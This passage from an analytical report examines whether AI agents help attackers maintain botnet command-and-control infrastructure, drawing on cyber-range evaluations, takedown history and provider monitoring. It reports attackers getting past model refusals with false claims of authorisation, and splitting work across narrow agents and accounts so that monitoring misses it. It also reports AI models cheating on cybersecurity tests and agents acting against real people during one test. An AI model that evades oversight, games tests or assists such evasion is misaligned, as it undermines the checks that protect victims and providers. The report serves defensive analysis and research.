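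Adding more agents may therefore help less with infrastructure than with break-ins. GTG-20006 avoided much of this difficulty by giving its agents jobs they could do separately, such as setting up a new domain or rebuilding one piece of malware. An attacker who can replace parts this easily has less need for an agent that understands the whole network.

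## What do controlled tests show, and what do they leave out?

The cases so far show what attackers did with AI, but not what the same attackers would have done without it. Trend Micro couldn't repeat bandcampro's work that afternoon with a different model, or with Sliver and no model. In a controlled test, researchers set the task, so they know what counts as success. They can give it to several models, or to people with and without a model, and repeat it to find out whether a success was typical or lucky.

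Researchers mostly test tasks that are easy to set up and score, such as breaking into a machine, which takes hours and either works or doesn't. Keeping a botnet alive for a month is harder to test.

### Eleven challenges out of fifty

For Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to base tests on the stages of an attack that take the most time, effort or knowledge. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and picked seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting traffic, injecting commands into a website's database, planting malicious scripts in web pages, and exploiting previously unknown flaws. They then used Mandiant's incident data and experts' estimates to identify the most demanding stages of each. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a stage that already takes little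 time or effort would make little difference to the attack as a whole.

The reported examples of AI use for command and control (C2) are surprisingly similar to the troubleshooting that administrators do every day. One person had trouble with text encoding in a file-sharing program, and another asked about routing rules in a web framework.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both warm-up tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

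| Skill | Success rate | Number solved (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding discovery and attribution | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues give only the percentages. The counts in the last column are probably right, because they reproduce those percentages and add up to 11 of 50. If so, one more success would have doubled either of the bottom two rates, and the gap between the top two means very little.

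The model often got commands slightly wrong, used options that didn't exist, or kept trying small variations on an approach that wasn't working. The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough capabilities.

These 2025 scores are too old to show what attackers can do today. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own set of challenges, and before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level ones. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That percentage isn't comparable with the earlier scores, because they come from a different set of challenges.

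The framework's ideas about measurement have aged better. It proposes comparing how long a task takes an AI with how long it takes a person using ordinary tools, which is the comparison needed to measure uplift. However, it mostly reports solve rates. The command-and-control techniques it covers are for opening and hiding channels, but an operator spends much more time keeping those channels working.

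### Getting servers and keeping them

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, comes closer to testing what a botnet operator does. AISI designed it to find out whether AI agents could copy themselves to new computers and stay running there. To do that, an agent has to obtain servers, install software on them and recover when something breaks.

The agents could set up servers at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some of these companies require and to build deployments that would last. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Ten attempts is generous for this kind of work, because an agent that breaks a command-and-control (C2) server on its first attempt may not be able to reach the bots for a second.

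An attacker working with an agent can get around the identity checks by personally renting the server, either under a false name or from a host that doesn't check identity, and then giving the agent the login. In early 2025, the models were weak at building something that lasts, which is the part of the work an attacker would most like to delegate. They have improved a great deal since, but these scores don't measure how much they have improved at this task.

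Another 2025 project, *Incalmo* by Singer and colleagues, shows how much a model's success depends on its scaffold. Singer and colleagues built ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 machines each. Incalmo let a model choose a general action, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and ordinary code worked out the commands. Smaller models using Incalmo fully succeeded in five of the ten networks, while larger models that typed their own commands fully succeeded in none.

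Incalmo removed the kind of error that had hampered Gemini 2.0 Flash. A botnet's control panel does a similar job, so an agent connected to a good panel may need less ability than one that starts from an empty server. Because the panel already existed, it would also be harder to tell how much the AI contributed to the result.

### From single challenges to whole networks

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) argues for moving beyond single hacking challenges because they are too simple and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI now also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines in which a model has to plan an attack and carry it through dozens of steps.

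AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

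Chance alone could explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the later version was stronger.

Both ranges contained planted weaknesses and no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. A harder set of tests, *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), put models under some defensive pressure. The models completed a fair number of tasks and sometimes altered their attack code to get past a machine's defences. But their results varied a lot from run to run, they left warning signs that defenders could find, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after the initial break-in. The last two problems matter most for infrastructure, because an operator has to stay hidden on hacked machines long after getting in.

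### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had network access but no login details, and were told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of a fictional company.

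| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

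Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that a model is reliable, but it may still fail sometimes. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

How the Astra models broke in is more relevant to infrastructure than the break-in itself. They formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Diagnosing a fault in a botnet takes the same kind of reasoning, so it is reasonable to expect that a model this good at investigating a hostile network would also be good at finding out why its own server isn't working. This is an inference, since AISI didn't test it.

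Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model also found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack for it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-secured critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-secured target given only a general goal. Neither condition requires a model to be able to run a botnet for a week. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating of the Astra models.

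### The work that starts after the break-in

Zero Energy ended when the model gained control of the research systems. Someone running a botnet would then have to keep that control. Nobody in the range cleaned an infected machine, suspended a server or blocked a domain, so the results don't show how the models would have performed against these measures.

The range had automated security software but no security team. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems directly, as if an attacker had already got a foothold. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Some of these differences make the test harder, because real users make mistakes that attackers can exploit and a bigger network has more ways in.

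The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's security, gave a reasonable assessment of the results. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said they were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies by themselves, according to Help Net Security.

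AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but an ordinary attacker would have to get past the safeguards first. According to AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an attacker would also need a way into the network and some means of avoiding or outrunning its defenders.

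Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In AISI's tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all five tried to get around the rules of cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An attacker breaking into a company wouldn't mind an unorthodox route, but an operator who tells an agent to get every bot showing as connected might find that the agent only changed the control panel's display, without connecting the bots.

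### Tests with people

A model's score when it works alone doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps a human attacker. The score may understate uplift because a person could steer the model away from dead ends, or overstate it because the person might not have needed the model. AISI did not measure uplift for the Astra models.

AISI also did not publish a human completion time for Zero Energy to compare with the model's 15.4 hours. Some news coverage compared the fastest run with the five months AISI had spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, those five months went into designing, building and securing the range, so the coverage compared the time taken to build it with the time a model took to complete it.

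*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan et al., 2024) reports an early controlled trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in hacking and half not. Each volunteer attempted one hacking challenge with internet access alone, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither the experts nor the novices made significantly more progress with the model.

The trial's best feature is that volunteers could search the internet in both rounds, so the researchers measured what the model added to other available help. But everyone used the model in the second round, after they had practiced, which should have made it look more useful than it was. The finding that Llama 3 was of little use is therefore more convincing. The result is almost no guide to current models, which can complete attacks on whole networks that the 2024 models couldn't have started.

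Tang and colleagues studied a university hacking contest that used newer models. All the participants had an AI assistant, so the study shows who did well with AI but not how much the AI improved their performance.

### From hours to months

None of these tests involve anything close to running a campaign for weeks without supervision. To try to estimate when AI systems will manage that, forecasters have extended a trend in the length of tasks that models can complete.

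The "time horizon" measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert four hours, though the model itself may not take that long.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks. Suppose that an unsupervised campaign needs a horizon of 192 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The number of doublings required is

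$$\log_2\left(\frac{192}{6.57}\right) \approx 4.9.$$

Over the longer run, horizons had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 4.9 doublings would take about 34 months, ending in late 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point and on how fast progress continues:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Date for a 192-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks: 6 h 34 min in December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
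| Cyber tasks: 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber tasks: 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Software tasks: 12 h in February 2026 | 7 months | Mid-2028 |
| Software tasks: 12 h in February 2026 | 4.2 months | Mid-2027 |

The cyber figures come from AISI, which estimated in November 2025 that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had changed this to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat even the faster trend. This alone brings the cyber forecast forward by two years. The 4.2 months is AISI's estimate for METR's software tasks since late 2024. (AISI derived it at 80% reliability, so using it for horizons at 50% assumes that both grow at the same rate.)

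The 12-hour figure is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and it is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too low.

The tests can no longer be used to check the forecast against the newest models, because they cannot measure the full extent of those models' abilities. By September, METR's tests gave no reliable figure beyond 16 hours, according to Ballerano (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* ("Is GPT-6 Astra really AGI, or are we not yet able to measure it?"). AISI's cyber suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In November,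 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still rapid and getting harder to measure. The forecast's threshold is twelve times METR's 16-hour limit, so a model could cross it without these tests detecting it.

### Is a month-long task the right threshold?

Many of an operator's jobs require a success rate above 50%. GPT-5.2's horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 55 minutes at 80%. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 192 hours in mid-2030, after 7.7 doublings. Failures are harder to recover from in running infrastructure than in break-ins, because an operator who sends a faulty update to every bot may have no way to send a correction.

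The tests also leave out abilities that a long campaign would need, namely staying hidden for months, coordinating many agents, and adapting to an opponent who is also adapting. An unsupervised system would need all of these at once, so the ability that improves most slowly would determine when such a system becomes possible.

Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that its agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

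Benchmark results may carry over well to the parts of running infrastructure that software can verify, such as whether a server responds and how many bots have checked in. But an agent can't look up whether the police are secretly watching the server, and an operator who is wrong about this may not find out until months later.

In another way, the 192-hour threshold is too demanding. Keeping a botnet running for a month mostly involves small, largely unrelated jobs, such as renewing a domain on Monday and replacing a relay on Thursday, rather than one month-long task. A fresh session can start each job from a short file of notes, as bandcampro's agent did. Models with a horizon of a few hours may already be able to do most of this work, provided that something starts a session when a fault occurs and that the models check their repairs. A long horizon matters more for a system that also has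 to choose victims, break in and make money unsupervised.

### What a direct test would need

None of these tests directly measures how much AI helps attackers run infrastructure. A test that did would need to last for weeks, because bots and servers disappear gradually and some mistakes take days to show. Each participant could receive the same simulated botnet, with a thousand bots, several servers and a layer of relays, and try to keep it running for a month on ten hours' work a week. At unpredictable times, including at night, the organisers would introduce faults such as a lapsed domain, a suspended account or an update that breaks some of the bots. A team of defenders would try to find the servers and shut them down.

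One group would get the best existing tools, including free control software, its documentation, monitoring scripts and a search engine. The other would get the same tools and an AI agent. The organisers would randomly assign beginners and experienced administrators to each group. They could then compare how many bots stayed reachable, how long repairs took, how many hours people worked and how often the defenders found them. If beginners without AI lost the botnet in the first week while beginners with AI kept it, that would be capability uplift. If both groups kept it but the group with AI worked half as long, that would be throughput uplift.

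Cost is one reason to expect few tests like this. A test needs about 64 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If all 128 people worked 40 hours at $50 an hour, their time would cost $256,000, not counting the defenders' pay. Getting separate answers for beginners and experts would roughly double the cost. That is a lot of money for a university department, though very little for a leading AI company.

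Safety is a harder problem. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The Zero Energy runs had no internet access. That is sensible for a test of breaking in, but much of an operator's work is dealing with hosts, domain sellers and payment companies that may cut off service at any moment. To cover that work, a closed test would need people to play those companies, including the hosts that ignore complaints.

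## Does faster rebuilding weaken takedowns?

Trend Micro generalizes from bandcampro's quick server move, arguing that AI makes C2 infrastructure disposable, so takedowns still work but have much less impact. If someone shut down his server, he could copy the same files to a new one and have the agent restore everything within minutes.

He never had to do this. He chose when to move, his old server was still running, and he still controlled the addresses that his bots contacted. A takedown could have taken away all of these advantages at once.

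Trend Micro's argument also depends on the assumptions that a takedown mainly removes servers and that operators used to be slow to replace them. Past takedowns give reasons to doubt both.

### What a takedown removes

Servers are usually the easiest part of a botnet to replace, but getting the bots to use a new one is harder. Each bot carries a contact address, often a domain, and some carry spares. If a host shuts down the server but the operator still owns the domain, the operator can point the domain at a new server and the bots will connect to it. If the police seize the domain, the bots contact the police instead, which investigators call "sinkholing". The operator may then have a working new server within six minutes but no bots connected to it. A new server also doesn't recover a machine whose owner has removed the malware.

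The Sality botnet was peer-to-peer, so it had no central server to seize. CrowdStrike had to analyze the malware in detail before it could cut off the infected computers, and one of its researchers called this the company's most complex botnet takedown, according to Martin (2026) in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Sality's operators would gain little from a new server unless they could also reach the infected computers again.

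Takedown operations can also lead to arrests and the seizure of money. Operation Endgame is an international police campaign against the malware that lets ransomware gangs into networks. Its first round, in May 2024, took down more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains and led to four arrests, according to Fortune (2024). In the May 2025 round, authorities obtained arrest warrants for 20 people and seized more than €3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025).

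Companies can cut off payments without taking down any servers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017. The booters' revenue fell significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency.

### How quickly operators returned

Operators have taken anywhere from a few hours to most of a year to come back:

| Target | Date of disruption | Time until servers or sites returned | What remained lost or came back later |
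|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | September 2020 | Less than a day | Probably several thousand bots |
| Emotet | January 2021 | About 10 months | Bots, which took about 2 months more |
| 48 booters | December 2022 | Median of 19 hours for the 25 that returned | 23 booters, and most visitors to the rest |
| 11 booters | May 2023 | Median of 42 hours | Nearly all visitors |
| Lumma | May 2025 | Weeks | Disputed |
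| DanaBot | May 2025 | About 6 months | Not reported |

The first two recoveries came before ChatGPT, and the booters recovered before AI agents could do much of this work. The later recoveries could have involved AI, but the companies that tracked them don't report that operators used it to rebuild their infrastructure. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (March 2026) described AI as "not yet widely observed at the infrastructure layer", though the company expected attackers to use AI more for evasion and resilience.

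The TrickBot disruption began when somebody sent its bots a false configuration that replaced the address of their C2 server with the infected machine's own address. Intel 471, a company that monitors cybercriminals, saw the real servers working again later that day. But repairing the servers didn't reconnect the bots that had accepted the false configuration, because they no longer had the servers' real address.

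Microsoft followed in October with court orders against TrickBot's servers. According to SecurityWeek, Intel 471 saw no significant effect at first, but about a week later it found that new control servers couldn't respond to the bots. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified, then 58 of the 59 the operators tried to add. In some cases, they took less than three hours to find a new server, trace its host, work out the legal route and disable it. One host acted within six minutes of hearing from them, as fast as bandcampro's agent set up his server.

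TrickBot survived this too, and thirteen months later it helped revive Emotet, a botnet that sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Lumen, a company that runs a large part of the internet's long-distance network, shows that a botnet's servers can recover well before its bots do. Emotet had a steady set of C2 servers from November 2021, but the number of bots began to rise notably only in mid-January. By early March, Lumen had counted about 130,000 bots in total since the return, compared with the 1.6 million devices Emotet had infected before the takedown. Faster server setup would have helped the operators little, because they had to infect new machines.

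### Two hours out of forty-two

Vu and colleagues provide the best measurements because they timed the technical work separately from the total downtime. In the first wave of booter seizures, the median site returned 19 hours after the police took its domain and 8 hours after its operator registered a new one. In the second wave, operators rebuilt faster, with a median of 2 hours after registering a new domain, but took longer to return overall, with a median of 42 hours after the seizure.

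Even if AI had eliminated those two hours, a typical booter in the second wave would still have been offline for about 40 hours. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one median from another and covers only 11 booters. Some operators waited to see what would happen next, and many bought a new domain only after losing the old one. Better preparation could have saved some of this time without AI. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of the 2018 seizures, found a booter that was popular again within three days, using a domain that had been registered six months earlier and left unused.

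The returning booters also struggled to get their customers back. Their replacement sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the seized sites had. Of the 23 first-wave booters that never returned, two openly gave up, advertising their domains and code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the others left quietly.

The first wave of takedowns cut the worldwide volume of DDoS attacks by 20% to 40%, but the volume recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had little visible effect. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small new booters rather than returning old ones. AI may therefore weaken takedowns more by helping newcomers enter the market than by helping seized booters rebuild. Running a booter's servers used to require a scarce skill, and a newcomer with an AI agent may need less of it.

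### Did Lumma recover?

Lumma is a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. In May 2025, police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, Lumma's main developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had also broken into its server and twice wiped every disk, including the backups. If this is true, an AI agent could have reinstalled the software but not recovered customer records that no longer existed.

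Trend Micro saw Lumma's infrastructure growing again within weeks of the takedown. It mentions AI only in describing how criminals spread the malware, partly through GitHub pages with AI-written descriptions. Lumma targeted slightly fewer of Trend Micro customers' accounts in May, but the number was back to normal by July. But ESET (2025), another security company, found that detections of Lumma fell by 86% in the second half of the year and thought it probably wouldn't return to its peak. Recorded Future still ranked Lumma first among password stealers, with more than 35% of the C2 servers it detected in 2025, but this figure includes the months before the takedown.

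Each company sees only part of the internet, which may explain some of the disagreement. ESET's figures also run to November, so they include a second setback. Trend Micro later reported that activity fell markedly and many customers moved to rival products after somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Activity rose again from the week of 20 October. Based on Trend Micro's evidence, exposing a few people seems to have hurt Lumma more than seizing 2,300 domains.

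### When quick repairs matter

The value of a faster repair depends on how often something breaks. Availability is the share of time that a system is working. If a server works for an average of $U$ hours before each disruption and then takes $R$ hours to repair, its availability is

$$A = \frac{U}{U + R}.$$

If a disruption comes after every 7 days of operation, cutting the repair time from 8 hours to 10 minutes raises availability from 168/176, or 95.5%, to 99.9%. If a disruption comes after every 12 hours of operation, the same cut raises availability from 12/20, or 60%, to 98.6%.

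| Working time before each disruption | Repair takes 8 hours | Repair takes 2 h 40 min | Repair takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 7 days | 95.5% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 12 hours | 60.0% | 81.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 hours | 27.3% | 52.9% | 94.7% |

Lumen found that Emotet C2 servers stayed active for an average of 29 days after the botnet's return. Microsoft acted against some of TrickBot's new servers in about 3 hours. The move by bandcampro took 2 hours 40 minutes, including his break.

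With one disruption a week, a ten-minute repair gives the operator about seven and a half more hours of service per week than an eight-hour repair. With a disruption every 12 hours, it gives about 65 more. AI-assisted repair helps most against defenders who keep removing servers as soon as they appear, as Microsoft did. Going from weekly to twelve-hourly disruptions cuts availability from 95.5% to 60% if repairs take eight hours, but only from 99.9% to 98.6% if they take ten minutes. This is the strongest argument for Trend Micro's warning, but few defenders could keep up that pace.

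Operators can get much the same benefit by renting more servers. If each server is available 60% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of five is working is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%. That is slightly better than the availability of a single server with ten-minute repairs. Emotet averaged 77 outer C2 servers a day by early March 2022. Spare servers help less against a coordinated takedown, which removes many at once, but they are a cheap alternative to an AI agent when hosts receive only occasional complaints.

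The formula also assumes that a repair restores everything. An Emotet operator would have dated the repair to November by counting only servers, but to January or later by counting bots. AI that speeds up infecting new machines could therefore matter more to recovery than AI that speeds up server setup.

### Aiming at what a new server can't restore

Defenders can respond by concentrating on what takes attackers longest to replace. Intel 471 argued in 2020 that seriously disrupting TrickBot would require removing the malware from infected machines in bulk while also acting against its servers and operators. One way to remove it is to send the bots an update that deletes the malware, but this raises legal and ethical problems because it changes computers without their owners' permission. Intel 471 also expected the operators to have little trouble finding new victims afterwards.

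Cutting off the supply of new victims addresses that weakness. In January 2026, the security company Synthient disclosed the flaw that the Kimwolf botnet was using to spread. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), though several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round of Endgame, police and companies took 235 servers and 257 domains from three malware operations and cleaned 681 websites that had been infecting visitors. They also recovered more than 6 million stolen logins, and some victims will be warned. Once a victim changes a password, the stolen one no longer works, however quickly the thief gets a new server.

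Trend Micro advises companies to look for suspicious behaviour instead of relying on fixed signatures, such as a file name, a server address or a distinctive piece of code. An AI agent can change any of these on request. But a bot still has to fetch instructions, so defenders may be able to spot a program that contacts the same outside server every few seconds, whatever it is called. Trend Micro concedes, however, that each contact looks much like an ordinary visit to a web page. An operator can also make the bots check in less often, though they will then take longer to respond to commands. Attackers such as GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt malware when security products detected it, could test new versions against behavioural detection too, but they would have to change what the malware does as well as how it looks.

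Trend Micro also recommends that defenders who remove a server block traffic to it and watch for bots that try to reconnect. A network company can block traffic to a server even when the host refuses to shut it down, as Lumen did with some of Emotet's servers. Blocking may become easier when a takedown pushes criminals out of reputable services. Before May 2025, Lumma hid most of its servers behind Cloudflare, which a company can't block without losing access to many legitimate websites. Recorded Future found that Lumma later moved mainly to hosts known for serving criminals, which most companies could block with little disruption. The move also made Lumma's servers harder for police to reach.

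Blocking works less well against peer-to-peer botnets. Lumen blocked the control servers it had identified for KadNap, a botnet of more than 14,000 devices, mostly Asus routers. But LeMagIT's *Botnets* reports that KadNap hides its control traffic among ordinary peer-to-peer traffic, so its operators can keep communicating with the bots.

### Are defenders getting faster too?

Defenders can now find new C2 servers with much less searching. *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) records the opening message that a piece of malware sends to its server, sends the same message to other addresses, and checks which ones reply as a C2 server would. This method worked for at least 72% of 1,842 recent samples of malware that infects routers, cameras and similar devices. The program searches mainly near servers it has already found, because C2 servers tend to cluster in the same ranges of internet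 addresses.

Starting from 11 known servers, BotScan found 33 more by testing a million of about 164 billion possible combinations of address and port (a numbered entry point on a computer). The next best method found about half as many with the same number of attempts. In two longer searches, BotScan found 896 live servers, 112 of them missing from three widely used lists of malicious addresses. But a server answered only about one in ten attempts to contact it, so a single scan will miss many.

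An operator who rebuilds a server with the same software at the same cheap host should be fairly easy to find this way. An AI agent could write a new greeting in minutes, but the malware on already infected machines works only with the old one. The operator would have to update those machines before losing the old server, or keep the old greeting and remain easy to recognise.

BotScan is ordinary automation, though, and there is little evidence from 2026 that AI has made takedowns faster. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), which reports the loss of 326 servers and 142 domains in June, doesn't mention AI, and neither does Help Net Security's account of the November round. The most promising use of AI may be analysing malware like Sality's, which took CrowdStrike a lot of expert work. AI agents already help attackers find flaws in unfamiliar software, so they should be able to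 help defenders find flaws in a botnet's malware.

Amdahl's law limits defenders as well. Microsoft had to return to court for new orders as TrickBot's operators added servers, and it depended on hosts around the world to act on its requests. AI can shorten the search for a server and perhaps the paperwork, but it can't make a judge available or make a foreign host cooperate. International police operations also take months to arrange. Endgame hit the password stealer StealC in June 2026 and took another 102 of its servers in November. Help Net Security doesn't report whether these were replacements or servers that the police had missed the first time. Either way, StealC's operators had five months between the two actions, which is enough time to set up a server without an AI agent.

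## What limits an attacker who relies on a monitored AI service?

Operators have always depended on companies that can cut them off, such as hosts, domain sellers and payment firms. An operator who works through Claude or Gemini also depends on the AI provider. The AI agent sends the provider every instruction it receives and the results of the commands it runs, and the provider can refuse the next request or close the account.

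An attacker who relies on a monitored AI service faces five constraints. The service may refuse requests. The provider may recognise a pattern across many requests, close the account mid-operation, or hold records that identify the attacker. The service also costs money and limits how much each account can use. The evidence is best on refusals, because attackers' own session logs record them. It is much thinner on detection, because only the provider knows what its monitoring caught, and it can't tell how much it missed.

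### Refusals

Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers in its study got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique, whichever company's model they used. False claims of authorisation often worked, both in that study and in the cases that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025.

But Talos's logs also include refusals that attackers didn't get past. When apparent novices asked a model to look for flaws in companies' systems, it often required proof of permission first. In one session it agreed to check for weaknesses but refused to change or delete anything on the live system. Another attacker, who wanted to find flaws in apps that run inside Telegram, spent a long time arguing with a model and then switched to one without safeguards. Talos treats this as evidence that safeguards do little. One provider's refusal can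 only stop an attacker from using that provider's service, and this one did, though it did little for the victims.

Recovered logs probably make refusals look less effective than they are. An attacker who gives up after one refusal leaves a few lines that no researcher will write about, while one who gets the model to comply may leave weeks of logs.

An attacker who relies on a model for upkeep has to get past its safeguards whenever something breaks, rather than just once to get a piece of malware. If a model refused one maintenance job in ten at random, the chance of getting through twenty jobs without a refusal would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The operator of the television botnet ran into this problem. An attacker can usually try again after a refusal, so the delay may be only a few minutes. A refusal is a bigger setback when the attacker doesn't understand the fault and has nobody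 else to ask.

The attackers Talos studied mostly relied on persuading models. Providers also use classifiers, separate programs that check requests and can block them before the model answers. A classifier can misjudge a request, but it doesn't take part in the conversation, so an attacker can't change its decision by arguing. Anthropic introduced new classifiers with its Opus 4.7 model on 16 April 2026, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026). Providers were changing their safeguards while some of the attackers Talos studied were active, so its finding may be out of date for some services.

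### Patterns across many sessions

A provider can tell little about a user's intent from a single coding question. Someone who asks for a program that collects status reports from many computers could be a network administrator, a student or a botnet's operator. But running a botnet through an agent takes many sessions over weeks, and the same machines, servers and faults keep coming up, which eventually reveals the purpose of the work.

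Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's monitoring has a 1% chance of recognising any one malicious session. It would catch 1% of attackers who ask a single question. If an attacker runs 200 sessions, about as many as Trend Micro found in bandcampro's logs, the chance of catching them at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Treating each session as an independent chance to detect the attacker overstates how likely the provider is to catch them, because if monitoring misclassifies an operator as an honest administrator in one session, it will probably do so again in the next.

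Honest administrators also work in long, repetitive sessions, and there are far more of them than attackers. Suppose that the same monitoring wrongly flags one honest session in 10,000, and that a million honest administrators and 100 attackers run 200 sessions each. It would flag about 87 attackers and 19,800 honest administrators, so about one in 230 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose thousands of paying customers, but waiting for stronger evidence would give attackers more time.

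Individual requests often don't distinguish attackers from honest administrators. The Turkish-speaking miner in Talos's study asked a model to find out why a server's login system was returning an error, which anyone who runs a server might ask. The results of commands can reveal more. Honest administrators rarely manage 2,000 televisions in other people's homes, and the model in the television case objected more strongly as more bots connected.

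An agent's notes can be even more revealing. Bandcampro's two-page summary of his botnet covered how to infect new machines and keep control of them, according to Help Net Security. The agent therefore sent Google a description of the botnet whenever it read the file. A provider that recognised such a file wouldn't need to piece together 200 sessions to detect the operation.

Attackers can make the pattern harder to see by dividing up the work. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit for unattended break-ins that its operators used for months in several campaigns. It had more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which had a full description of the mission. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused anything, and it blames safeguards that check each request separately. Monitoring a whole account could link the requests, but it would not help if the operator had spread the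 work over accounts at several companies, since no company would then have all the requests.

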